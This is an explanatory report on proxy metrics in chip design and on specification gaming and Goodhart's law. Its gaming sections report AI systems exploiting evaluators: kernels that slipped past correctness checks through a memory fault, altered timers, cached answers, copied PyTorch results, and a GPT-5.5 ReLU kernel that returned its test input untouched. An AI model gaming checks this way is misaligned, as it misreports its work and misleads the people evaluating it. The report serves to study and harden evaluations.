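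Goldie and colleagues pointed out that the 2023 study had found a weak but positive correlation between proxy cost and most final metrics, for example 0.26 with routed wire length and 0.20 with WNS. They objected that the study covered only one 45-nanometre circuit and only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9. They also noted that AutoDMP's developers found that similar proxies do correlate with final metrics, and that weak proxies are common in machine learning, such as next-word prediction for training language models.

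The objection to the cut-off is partly right, because a narrow range of scores usually lowers a correlation. But a placer makes its final choice among layouts with good scores, so the correlation within that range matters most. The comparison with language models is less convincing. Training averages a noisy signal over a huge number of examples, but a design team manufactures only one layout, so the noise in its score does not average out.

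The re-test only partly answers the objection about technology. It repeated the correlation study in a 7-nanometre technology, where the correlation with WNS was weaker than before, but it again covered only one circuit.

Google also argues that AlphaChip works in production. Goldie and colleagues list 10 of its layouts in Google's TPU v5e AI processor, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind adds that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips. Google is unlikely to manufacture layouts that miss their requirements, so this is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts can be made to work. It is weaker evidence that a lower proxy cost means a better chip. The advantage that Google DeepMind charts over its own engineers' layouts is in wire length, which is itself a proxy.

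In a blind study from 2020, the engineer responsible for each of 20 processor blocks ranked anonymous placements by their final metrics, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. According to Goldie and colleagues, AlphaChip had the best placement most often, ahead of human experts. It beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. If the results are as described, minimising the proxy cost led to good final metrics on Google's own blocks. Outsiders can't check the results, because the blocks are confidential and the vendors' licences prohibit public comparisons.

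Much of the dispute is about whether AlphaChip minimises the proxy cost better than annealing does, which matters to a chip designer only if a lower proxy cost leads to a better chip. In six of the nine comparisons between annealing and pre-trained AlphaChip, the layout with the lower proxy cost had the worse total negative slack, a mismatch that improving the search would not fix.

### Other AI placers

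Other AI-based placers have the same problem as AlphaChip. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called ChiPBench to run six of them through the complete design flow on 20 circuits, and judged the final results unsatisfactory. According to Chen and Han, all six did worse on PPA than the baseline, Hier-RTLMP, a conventional macro placer in the open-source OpenROAD tools. The correlation between the macros' HPWL and WNS was only −0.08.

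Chen and Han compare several placers on five of the benchmark's circuits. DREAMPlace, the placer whose settings AutoDMP tunes, had the lowest HPWL among the earlier methods but the worst timing. On average, its WNS was 61 per cent worse than the baseline's and its TNS 92 per cent worse.

AutoDMP's WNS was 20 per cent worse than the baseline's and its TNS 76 per cent worse, but the results varied greatly between circuits. On one BlackParrot block its WNS was better, at half the baseline's, while on a version of Ariane with 136 macros its TNS was 3.7 times as large as the baseline's.

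AutoDMP can shorten wires and still worsen timing because none of its three measures (wire length, density and congestion) depends on which wires are on slow paths. Chen and Han add that AutoDMP computes these measures before routing, which leaves out the delays from detours. Wang and colleagues point out that such measures also leave out regularity and dataflow. A regular layout arranges macros in orderly groups, which tends to leave large open areas for cells and wires. Dataflow is the route that data takes through the circuit. Hier-RTLMP groups macros using the structure of the RTL code and its dataflow, so it can keep a heavily used path short even when another arrangement would have a lower total wire length.

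### The case for wire length

One reason to keep using wire length despite these results is that, as *See it to Place it* argues, the final metrics also depend on later steps. Comparing placers by wire length avoids crediting or blaming them for what the routing tool does. This concern is reasonable, since TNS varies between nearly identical runs. But it doesn't show that the placer with the shortest wires will produce the fastest chip.

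Sometimes only proxy measurements are available. Google's public version of Ariane contains no timing or layout data for the later steps, so Cheng and colleagues could report only wire length and proxy cost for it. Their claim that annealing beats AlphaChip on Google's 7-nanometre test case therefore rests on proxies.

Wire length also predicts power well when layouts differ widely. In the 45-nanometre BlackParrot results above, the six layouts rank in the same order by routed wire length as by power, and the same is true in the 12-nanometre technology. Extra wire adds to switching power anywhere on the chip, but it limits clock speed only on the slowest paths.

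### When timing estimates become reliable

A tool can estimate timing at several points between HPWL and full routing. To test how reliable these estimates are, Chen and Han varied the settings of OpenROAD's macro placer to produce 20 placements for each of ten circuits. They ran all 200 through the flow and recorded timing at each stage. They compared each stage's ranking of the placements with the ranking by final WNS, using the Spearman correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1.

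| Measurement | Average correlation with final WNS | Range over the ten circuits | Hours per placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock tree | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock tree | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (by definition) | – | 3.7 |

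Half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) ranked the placements no better than chance, and so did the timing estimate made before the clock tree was added. That early estimate relies on assumptions about when the clock reaches each register and which way each wire will run. Adding the clock tree improved the ranking on some circuits, but on two it still correlated negatively with the final ranking. The estimate made after global routing was reliable on all ten circuits and took about a twentieth of the computation needed for detailed routing.

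With 20 placements per circuit, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.45 on a single circuit, so the averages are more informative than the individual values. All the placements also came from one placer and may have differed too little in wire length for HPWL to separate them. Chen and Han have not repeated the study with placements from DREAMPlace.

*AgenticPD* already compares its candidates at this later stage, after global routing, and the 2026 contest of ISPD, a physical design conference, compares its entries then too. The contest's program first checks that a layout is legal and that its circuit is logically equivalent to the original, and only then routes it globally and reports timing and power.

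### Optimising a better proxy

Even 0.2 hours is too long for a placer that adjusts its layout thousands of times. It can instead use a *surrogate model*, which is trained to estimate the later measurement from the placement alone. The model's accuracy depends on the measurements used to train it.

According to Chen and Han, the 2025 system LaMPlace predicts timing from the distances between macros, and an evolutionary search uses the predictions to place each macro. LaMPlace is trained on timing estimates made before the clock tree is built, and estimates from that stage had a correlation of 0.05 with final WNS. On the five ChiPBench circuits, its WNS was 32 per cent worse than the baseline's and its TNS 36 per cent worse. But on Superblue16, an older benchmark circuit, it had by far the best WNS of the five methods compared.

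PPAPlace trains on timing after global routing instead. Chen and Han collected 500 placements for each of ten circuits, which took about 63 hours with 16 routing processes in parallel. With detailed routing, collecting the same data would have taken about 48 days. The model combines one neural network that processes the connections between macros with another that processes a map of cell density, pins and expected congestion.

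Accuracy depended heavily on the training data. With the same model, the Kendall correlation between predicted and actual WNS was 0.13 after training on timing from before the clock tree was built, 0.31 with timing after global routing, and 0.34 with timing after detailed routing. When Chen and Han trained the model on nine circuits and tested it on the tenth, the correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.28, depending on the circuit tested.

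Because the model is differentiable, a program can calculate how a small movement of each cell would change the predicted timing. PPAPlace uses this in two steps:

1. DREAMPlace runs for 200 iterations with its usual objective. The program then adds predicted WNS and TNS to the objective and gradually increases their weight.
2. Once the placement is finished, the program moves the macros in small steps that improve the predicted timing. It keeps the version with the best prediction, removes any overlaps and places the standard cells again.

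After detailed routing, WNS was on average 22 per cent better than the baseline's and TNS 51 per cent better, while power was almost unchanged. On the two Ariane circuits, whose design family was not in the training data, the gains were smaller, at 15 per cent for WNS and 38 per cent for TNS. Chen and Han chose the weight for predicted timing using one of the five test circuits, which may overstate the gains on that circuit.

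Placers can also improve timing without a learned predictor. Re²MaP, which uses hand-written objective terms, improved WNS by 11 per cent and TNS by 39 per cent over the same baseline, although its standard cells were placed differently.

Even this better proxy was reliable only up to a point. On one SweRV processor circuit, raising the weight of predicted timing from 0.001 to 0.01 improved WNS from 0.92 to 0.82 of the baseline's, but raising it to 0.05 worsened WNS to 0.90. In the second step, actual WNS improved from 0.82 to 0.76 over the first 20 movements, closely following the prediction, but it began to get worse after about 22 because the layout no longer resembled those in the training data.

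## What have design optimisers exploited in their objectives?

PPAPlace's later moves worsened the timing because its predictions had become inaccurate. Even with accurate predictions, an optimiser can earn a high score from a design that whoever wrote the objective would reject on sight. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use that term for behaviour that meets an objective literally but does not achieve the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

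Not every bad result is specification gaming. Verilog code that doesn't compile is an ordinary failure, because it fails the stated objective too. Half-perimeter wirelength is a poor predictor of timing even among layouts that nobody has tuned to reduce it. Some surprising solutions are real improvements. Krakovna and colleagues cite Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that human experts had not expected. PrefixRL's adders are a comparable case in circuit design, because their advantage largely held up in a commercial tool that the agents had never trained with.

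Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from gaming to welcome novelty, and they know of no objective way to divide it. Solutions at both ends score well, so someone has to find out how a design achieved its score and decide whether that is acceptable. That decision doesn't depend on the optimiser's intentions, and some of the best-known cases come from random mutation and selection, which involve no intent.

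In circuit design and neighbouring fields, optimisers have exploited unstated requirements, test conditions, faults in the evaluating program, and benchmarks that covered too little. Some cases fit more than one of these descriptions.

### A requirement that nobody stated

In its November post, OpenAI describes a test of its models on two open-source processor cores. PicoRV32 is a compact core for FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture. Ibex is the processor in the OpenTitan security chip. The models had to maximise throughput, measured in instructions per second. To calculate throughput, OpenAI took the geometric mean of instructions per clock cycle over simulated workloads the models had not seen, and multiplied it by a maximum clock frequency estimated with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. A design scored zero if it failed a check of its outputs or used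 more than 16 times the original core's area. For each core, OpenAI scored the best throughput it observed as 1.0.

In one task, the models improved the core's existing code. In the other, they designed a core from written requirements and templates showing how it connects to the rest of the system. OpenAI ran the models with several budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At about 112,000 tokens per run, all five models scored higher on both cores when they worked from written requirements.

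Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* called this result unsurprising but left out the caveat in OpenAI's post that the original cores contain some additional instructions, as well as performance counters, which record events such as completed instructions. A model that starts from written requirements could omit these features. They may do little for throughput on the test workloads, so omitting them might not lower the core's score. It might also leave less logic to fit into each clock cycle. But software that relies on those features would not work properly.

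OpenAI offers this only as a possible explanation for part of the advantage. The full evaluation included 9,881 scored runs, but the post doesn't give the number of designs that lacked the features or compare their scores with those of complete designs, and nobody has measured how much any model gained from this loophole in the test. Another plausible explanation is that a model that starts afresh can choose the number of pipeline stages, while a model that edits an existing core has to work around earlier decisions. In PicoRV32, those decisions favoured small size over speed.

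The area limit was also loose. A core with 15 times the original area would have outscored one of the original size if its throughput were 1 per cent higher, although few chip companies would prefer it. The clock frequency came from synthesis, before the wires were laid out.

OpenAI suggests requiring the missing features, setting a tighter area limit, and checking timing after physical synthesis, which accounts for cell positions. The published scores include none of these corrections.

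### Circuits that depended on the laboratory

Adrian Thompson's temperature-sensitive circuit exploited the conditions of its test. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, set out to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. It could use 100 logic cells in one corner of an FPGA, but no clock. A genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 designs, each a string of 1,800 configuration bits, and produced new designs by recombining and mutating the better ones. It loaded every design onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and calculated

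fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (total output during 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total output during 10 kHz bursts) |

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With both set to 1, such a circuit earned a small score because the equipment measured the two tones slightly differently, and the search got stuck on circuits of this kind.

After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly. Thompson then fixed as many cells as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output. They probably acted on their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

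The circuit worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, centred on about 31 °C, but its output flickered at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent.

Thompson did not consider this cheating. He had deliberately removed the usual design rules to see how evolution would use the chip's physics, and he wrote that nobody could reasonably expect the circuit to work outside the temperature range in which it had evolved. The circuit was a legitimate surprise for his research, but it would be defective as a product because customers expect a chip to work in a cold room. He proposed keeping the formula but testing each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, with a score that depended on all of them. He had some reason for optimism, because evolution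 restored perfect performance within 100 generations after the move to a new region.

A few years later, the same approach produced a circuit that didn't do its task at all. In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, described Layzell's attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate a regular signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target was 25 kilohertz. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so at first the search had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore added a reward for the strength of the output, even if it was only noise:

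fitness = amplitude + k × (lowest frequency / highest frequency) × (target − distance from target)

The frequencies came from 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, and the ratio rewarded a steady signal. The second term applied only above 60 hertz, because a circuit might otherwise have scored by picking up 50-hertz mains hum.

Layzell had anticipated one outside signal, but not radio waves from nearby computers. Some circuits scored well by amplifying these waves, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to pass for oscillation. An oscilloscope revealed the problem by showing that the output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly.

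Of the 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. A few of these stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve, so they valued the radio as a discovery. They warned that constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand but rule out unconventional designs like this one. An engineer who needed an oscillator would have described the same circuit as specification gaming.

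### Faults in the evaluator

The best recent figures come from GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. As with many chip objectives, the evaluator checks that a candidate gives the right results and then scores it on a physical measurement, in this case its running time.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with an evolutionary search to write kernels. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside analysts could not confirm these figures. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited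 a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

Sakana AI confirmed the finding in a statement, which the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. It apologised, strengthened its evaluation code and said it would revise its paper. The company had also found other kinds of exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, counted such exploits systematically. It rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5 per cent of about 4,060. Four types accounted for nearly all of them:

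| What the submission did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated at lower precision and converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did part of the work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored answers during the correctness check and reused them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

The benchmark detected these submissions with checks while the kernels ran and with a language model that read their code. Altering the timer is clearly gaming, but lower precision, the most common item in the table, is debatable because it makes the calculation faster and many users accept it for neural networks. It counts as an exploit here because the task specified 32-bit arithmetic and the correctness check's tolerance was wide enough to let 16-bit arithmetic through.

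In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a different form of reduced precision as normal practice. They re-examined KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel problems on which language models had appeared to beat PyTorch. The original comparison ran PyTorch in full 32-bit mode. On recent NVIDIA processors, users can switch with a single command to TF32, a faster mode with negligible loss of accuracy. A model's kernel that used TF32 could therefore look much faster than PyTorch without being any better than what users already had. Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for PyTorch as well.

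The correctness check could also be gamed, because its test inputs were all random numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it doesn't change these inputs. For the ReLU problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test input and returned it untouched. The kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times. In a set of 100 problems, increasing one speedup from 1 to 374 raises the geometric mean by about 6 per cent.

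To catch such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues repeated the check with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They kept the input shapes fixed because writing a kernel for one known shape is a legitimate way to make it faster.

With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On the middle level of difficulty, most of the fall was unrelated to gaming. The fairer baseline alone reduced the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the extra tests reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85. The extra tests mattered more on the simplest problems, where they lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 with the original baseline.

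Zhang and colleagues attribute failures on 11.6 per cent of the problems to shortcuts that worked only on the original inputs. Some of these failures may be ordinary errors, since a number can overflow when a kernel runs on larger inputs.

Training a model on such a score can spread an exploit. *Kevin* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on kernel problems with a small model that often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. Its explanation is that when the model could not solve a problem, the copies were probably the only answers to earn any reward. Training methods of this kind compare each answer with the others for the same problem. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, and the method subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one copy earns 1 and the other 15 answers earn 0, the copy gets a training signal of 3.9.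 If eight genuine kernels also earn 1, its signal drops to 0.9.

*Kevin* therefore switched to a more capable model, which copied less but still gamed the reward. On problems that called for merging several operations into one kernel, it merged the simple ones and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The next version of the reward gave zero to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations. This closed the loophole but also ruled out using PyTorch's convolution when it is already fast, which a sensible programmer might do.

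Krakovna and colleagues expected gaming to become more of a problem as algorithms improve, because a good algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poor one would miss. *Kevin* associates gaming with models that are too weak for their task. Both can be right. An optimiser with no better way to score can copy the reference without any skill, but exploiting a memory fault takes some ability.

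*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of exploit from its own training runs. In some, a custom kernel ran but nothing used its result. In others, PyTorch computed the answer and the custom kernel only copied it. The team added an analysis that traces whether a kernel's output can reach the final result, and a language model that judges the code. The tracing should catch the unused kernel, but catching the copying kernel probably requires the judge, because its output does reach the final result.

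### Weak tests for circuits

An evaluator of chip designs can fail in the same way when its tests are incomplete. The design program checks a candidate with a testbench, which feeds signals into a simulated circuit and compares the outputs with the correct ones. If the testbench never resets the circuit, for example, a version without reset logic passes and takes less area. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) regards such cuts in functionality, intentional or not, as the most common way designs get undeserved PPA scores.

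Bhadra used mutation testing to measure how much testbenches miss. A program inserts small faults into a correct circuit, such as an inverted comparison or a missing reset, and records the share that the testbench detects. Bhadra set 95 per cent as the minimum for a good testbench and audited 46 circuits from RTLLM v2.0, the benchmark on which Zhou and colleagues tested Alpha-RTL. The testbenches for 72 per cent of the circuits fell below that minimum. Three testbenches detected no faults, and two of these missed even an inverted main output.

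The audit weakens the evidence from any optimiser that used the public testbenches to check correctness, though it doesn't show that any optimiser has exploited these gaps. Under Alpha-RTL's reward, no saving in area can make up for a failed test, but this protects a function only if some test covers it.

Bhadra found a similar problem in his own benchmark of 60 circuits. All 60 testbenches at first appeared to meet the minimum, but only 46 did after two corrections to the measurement. Ten of the testbenches had been revised specifically to reach 95 per cent, from a median of 77.5 per cent. This was done partly by excluding faults as undetectable, using a procedure that turned out to be unsound, instead of writing better tests. Seven of the ten now fall short again. Here the people who wrote the tests were optimising the measure of test quality.

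The program that reads the test result can also be at fault. *iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes training a coding model partly on RTL tasks, found that a testbench could finish without reporting success or failure, and that the training system could mistake this for a valid result. The corrected rule gives a reward of 1 only for an explicit pass, 0 for a failed design and −1 if a technical problem prevented a verdict. The separate value matters because some runs failed before the simulator reached the candidate, for example when an input file was missing. Counting these runs as failures would have penalised untested designs, which is an ordinary error rather than gaming.

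### A benchmark that was too narrow

People, like programs, can game an objective. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes benchmarks that companies use to compare processors. A company uses a compiler of its choice to turn the source code of SPEC's programs into processor instructions, then runs them on its machine. In SPEC CPU 2017, the overall score for a suite combines the results of 10 or 13 programs. Buyers use this score as a proxy for how fast a machine will run their own software.

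In early 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used prior knowledge of the code and data in one benchmark program, xalancbmk, to speed it up with a narrowly applicable transformation. The program converts XML documents into other formats. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that the ruling affected more than 2,600 published results, mostly for Sapphire Rapids server processors. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit.

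ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* illustrates the effect by comparing two servers. Each had two 60-core Intel processors with almost identical cores. The newer server had higher clock speeds and used a later version of the compiler that lacked the transformation. It was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk.

ServeTheHome estimates that the transformation raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. SPEC's overall score is a geometric mean, so a compiler that speeds up only one program out of ten has to make it about 63 per cent faster to raise the score by 5 per cent. A buyer who runs other software would see none of this gain.

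SPEC added a note to each affected result, left the results in its database for reference and stopped publishing new ones that use the transformation. Its rules already required any method for improving performance to help programs outside the benchmark too, and required the vendor to recommend it for them (SPEC, 2020). SPEC can also demand a new test, ask a company to make an optimisation more general, or replace programs in the suite.

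These rules are hard to apply because every compiler developer studies benchmark programs, and many optimisations that start there also help other software. SPEC acknowledges that these are sometimes hard to separate from optimisations that only target its benchmarks. A reader commenting on ServeTheHome's article suggested that other document converters might contain similar code, in which case the transformation could have had some wider use. Under SPEC's rules, the company must show such wider use, because the tester has to be able to make a credible public claim that real applications may benefit.

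### How common is gaming?

Collections of examples can't show how often optimisers exploit their objectives. Krakovna and colleagues gathered about 60 cases from existing lists and from other researchers' contributions. People are more likely to pass on a strange or amusing result than a routine success, and nobody recorded how many optimisation runs produced nothing unusual. The collection shows that exploitation occurs in many kinds of task, but it would look much the same whether one run in ten or one in 10,000 went wrong.

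The studies that give a total are more useful, though their rates depend on the task and on what each study counts. SOL-ExecBench's rate of 14.5 per cent falls to about 8 per cent if reduced precision doesn't count as an exploit. This rate is a share of submissions, while KernelBench-Verified's 11.6 per cent is a share of problems, so the two are not comparable. Neither study gives a rate for chip design, where the evaluators and available shortcuts are different.

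Reported rates also exclude exploits that the checks missed. Sakana AI published its speedups before an outsider looked at the kernels, and SPEC had approved more than 2,600 published processor results before the ruling on Intel's compiler.

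## Why does picking the best score on an imperfect metric disappoint?

A search can disappoint even if no design exploits a loophole in the metric. Suppose a team generates 100 layouts, scores each with an unbiased but inexact metric, and keeps the best. That layout will usually turn out worse than its score suggests, and under some conditions a longer search makes the result even worse.

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in British monetary policy. In 1975 he remarked that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). For example, spending may long have risen and fallen with the money supply. If a central bank then restricts the money supply to hold down spending, banks and borrowers have a reason to find other forms of credit,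 and the old relation weakens.

The better-known, broader version of Goodhart's law, that any measure loses its value once people use it as a target, is too strong as a general rule. PrefixRL's agents targeted synthesis results, and their adders still did well in a different tool. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the broader version to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin, which Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997.

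### Four ways for a metric to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because a proxy metric reflects true quality plus some error, so picking the best score selects for both quality and a favourable error. For example, AlphaChip's proxy cost estimates congestion, and the layout with the lowest cost is likely to be one whose congestion the formula underestimates. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

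In **extremal** Goodhart, optimisation can produce designs unlike those used to establish the relation between proxy and quality, and the relation may not hold for them. One cause is a model that was only ever approximately right. PPAPlace's timing predictions, for instance, failed once its macros had moved too far from the layouts in the training data.

The other cause is that the relation between the metric and the goal itself changes at some point. Reducing congestion helps a layout that the router cannot finish, but it may do nothing for one that already routes well. Cheng and colleagues compared placements of MemPoolGroup, a design with 324 macros, in the 7-nanometre ASAP7 technology. AlphaChip's placement had a congestion score of 0.81 and the human expert's had 1.33, where lower is better. Both layouts finished routing with similar numbers of rule violations, and the human's total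 negative slack was less than a third of AlphaChip's.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law to interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when an action improves the metric without affecting what made it track quality. Suppose past layouts with few repair buffers were usually fast because good placement leads to both. A team that picks finished layouts with few buffers will still tend to get fast ones. But if the team stops the tool from inserting any buffers, the count falls to zero and the paths that miss timing still miss it.

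In the **adversarial** form of Goodhart's law, someone with different goals can respond to the metric. Intel's compiler transformation for one SPEC program fits this form, since buyers wanted fast machines and Intel gained from a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them.

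The difference between the causal and adversarial forms depends on who acts. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher changes students' grades. This is causal if the teacher is the one relying on the grades, and adversarial if someone else uses them to judge the teacher.

### What is the best of n worth?

A short calculation shows how much quality the regressional form costs. Suppose that a team generates n independent layouts and can afford only a proxy for each. Express the proxy and the true quality in standard deviations from their averages, with higher values better, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. True quality then has two parts:

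true quality = ρ × proxy + √(1 − ρ²) × e

Here e has an average of zero and is independent of the proxy. Because the team chooses by the proxy alone, e also averages zero for the chosen layout. Therefore:

expected true quality of the choice = ρ × E[max of n]

E[max of n] is the expected largest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly, from 1.54 for 10 draws to 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.

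Kendall's correlation τ converts to ρ under the same assumption:

ρ = sin(πτ/2)

For AlphaChip's proxy cost and routed wire length, τ was 0.40, which gives a ρ of 0.59. The layout with the best proxy cost out of 100 should be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average in wire length, compared with 2.5 for a perfect metric. For worst negative slack (WNS), τ was 0.05, which gives a ρ of 0.08 and an expected gain of only 0.2 standard deviations.

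In nine repeated AlphaChip runs on the same circuit, the standard deviation was 1.5 per cent for wire length and about 30 picoseconds for WNS. If layouts vary by that much, choosing the best of 100 would save about 2 per cent of the wire and 6 picoseconds on a 900-picosecond clock.

These figures assume normality and come from 30 placements of one circuit, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. With so few placements, each τ could be off by about 0.25 in either direction, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.1 standard deviations for wire length, and from −0.8 to 1.1 for WNS.

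The sign of the WNS result is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues print slack as negative numbers and do not state whether they reversed the sign before calculating the correlation. If they did not, layouts with a lower proxy cost had slightly worse timing, and the best of 100 by proxy cost would have timing 0.2 standard deviations worse than average. In the nine repeated runs, a lower proxy cost mostly went with better total negative slack, which supports the more optimistic reading.

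The formula also shows when a better metric helps more than a longer search. Choosing between two layouts with a ρ of 0.59 gains 0.33 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.30 gained by choosing among 10,000 with a ρ of 0.08.

A less accurate metric can be the better choice if it is fast enough to evaluate many more placements. In Chen and Han's measurements, timing after global routing took 0.2 hours per placement and had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with final WNS, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.87. In 20 hours, a team could evaluate 100 placements this way or five with detailed routing. If the formula holds, the top scorer among the 100 would be 2.2 standard deviations above average, and the top scorer among the five only 1.2. The team could rank more than 2,000 placements by half-perimeter wirelength in the same time, but with an average correlation of −0.03, the choice would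 be no better than random.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the corresponding formula for reading a single score. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, both are normal and the noise averages zero, then:

expected quality = average + (score − average) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

When quality and noise vary equally, half of the winner's lead over the average is noise. Expected quality still rises with the score, so under these assumptions a longer search never makes the expected result worse. If quality falls as the score rises, something else must be causing it.

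### The optimiser's curse

In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler coined the term *optimiser's curse* for the disappointment that follows from choosing the option with the best estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the best one is likely to be too high, because the choice favours options that were overestimated.

For the same reason, the best of several tool runs is a poor guide to the next one. Cheng and colleagues ran simulated annealing on Ariane with ten random seeds. The average WNS was −105 picoseconds, with a standard deviation of 21, and the best was −70. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution should be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, which here is about −73. Luck is therefore enough to explain the best run, and the best guess for an eleventh seed is the average, −105.

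The team can save the layout from the best run, and its calculated slack stays at −70 picoseconds. The problem comes when someone fixes a bug in the circuit and has to repeat the flow, or when a researcher reports the best run as what the method achieves.

It also affects the choice of tool settings. Suppose an engineer tries 20 settings once each. The true average slack varies between settings with a standard deviation of 10 picoseconds, and repeated runs of one setting vary with a standard deviation of 20. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 22, and the best score should be about 42 picoseconds above the average. Only a fifth of the variance in scores comes from real differences between settings, so the winner's expected real advantage is 8 picoseconds, and the other 34 will probably disappear when the engineer runs that setting again. Averaging four runs of each setting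 would reduce the winner's apparent lead to 26 picoseconds but raise its expected real advantage to 13.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional form of Goodhart's law as the easiest to overcome, using Bayesian reasoning. In this example, the engineer would multiply a lead from a single run by 0.2 and a lead from four runs by 0.5. This correction gives a realistic forecast, but it can change the winner only if some settings have had more runs than others. For example, a setting that leads by 30 picoseconds after one run has an expected advantage of 6 picoseconds, while one that leads by 20 after four runs has an expected advantage of 10.

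### Rare but very large errors

If errors follow a normal distribution, an error of many standard deviations almost never happens. But design evaluators sometimes make errors that large. A timing tool reported zero delay for some tiny circuits, and a kernel that did no work was credited with a 374x speedup.

Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with true quality, except that one design in 1,000 triggers a fault in the evaluator and scores 20 standard deviations above average, whatever its quality. A search that evaluates any of these faulty cases will pick one of them, and the chosen design's expected quality is only average.

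| Designs searched | Chance of at least one fault | Expected true quality of the winner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0 |

Using the proxy to pick the best of 100 designs helps, but using it to pick the best of 10,000 almost certainly yields a design no better than a random one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They write the score as true quality plus error and consider all designs that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises without limit, the expected quality of these designs falls back to the overall average if:

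- the error is independent of quality
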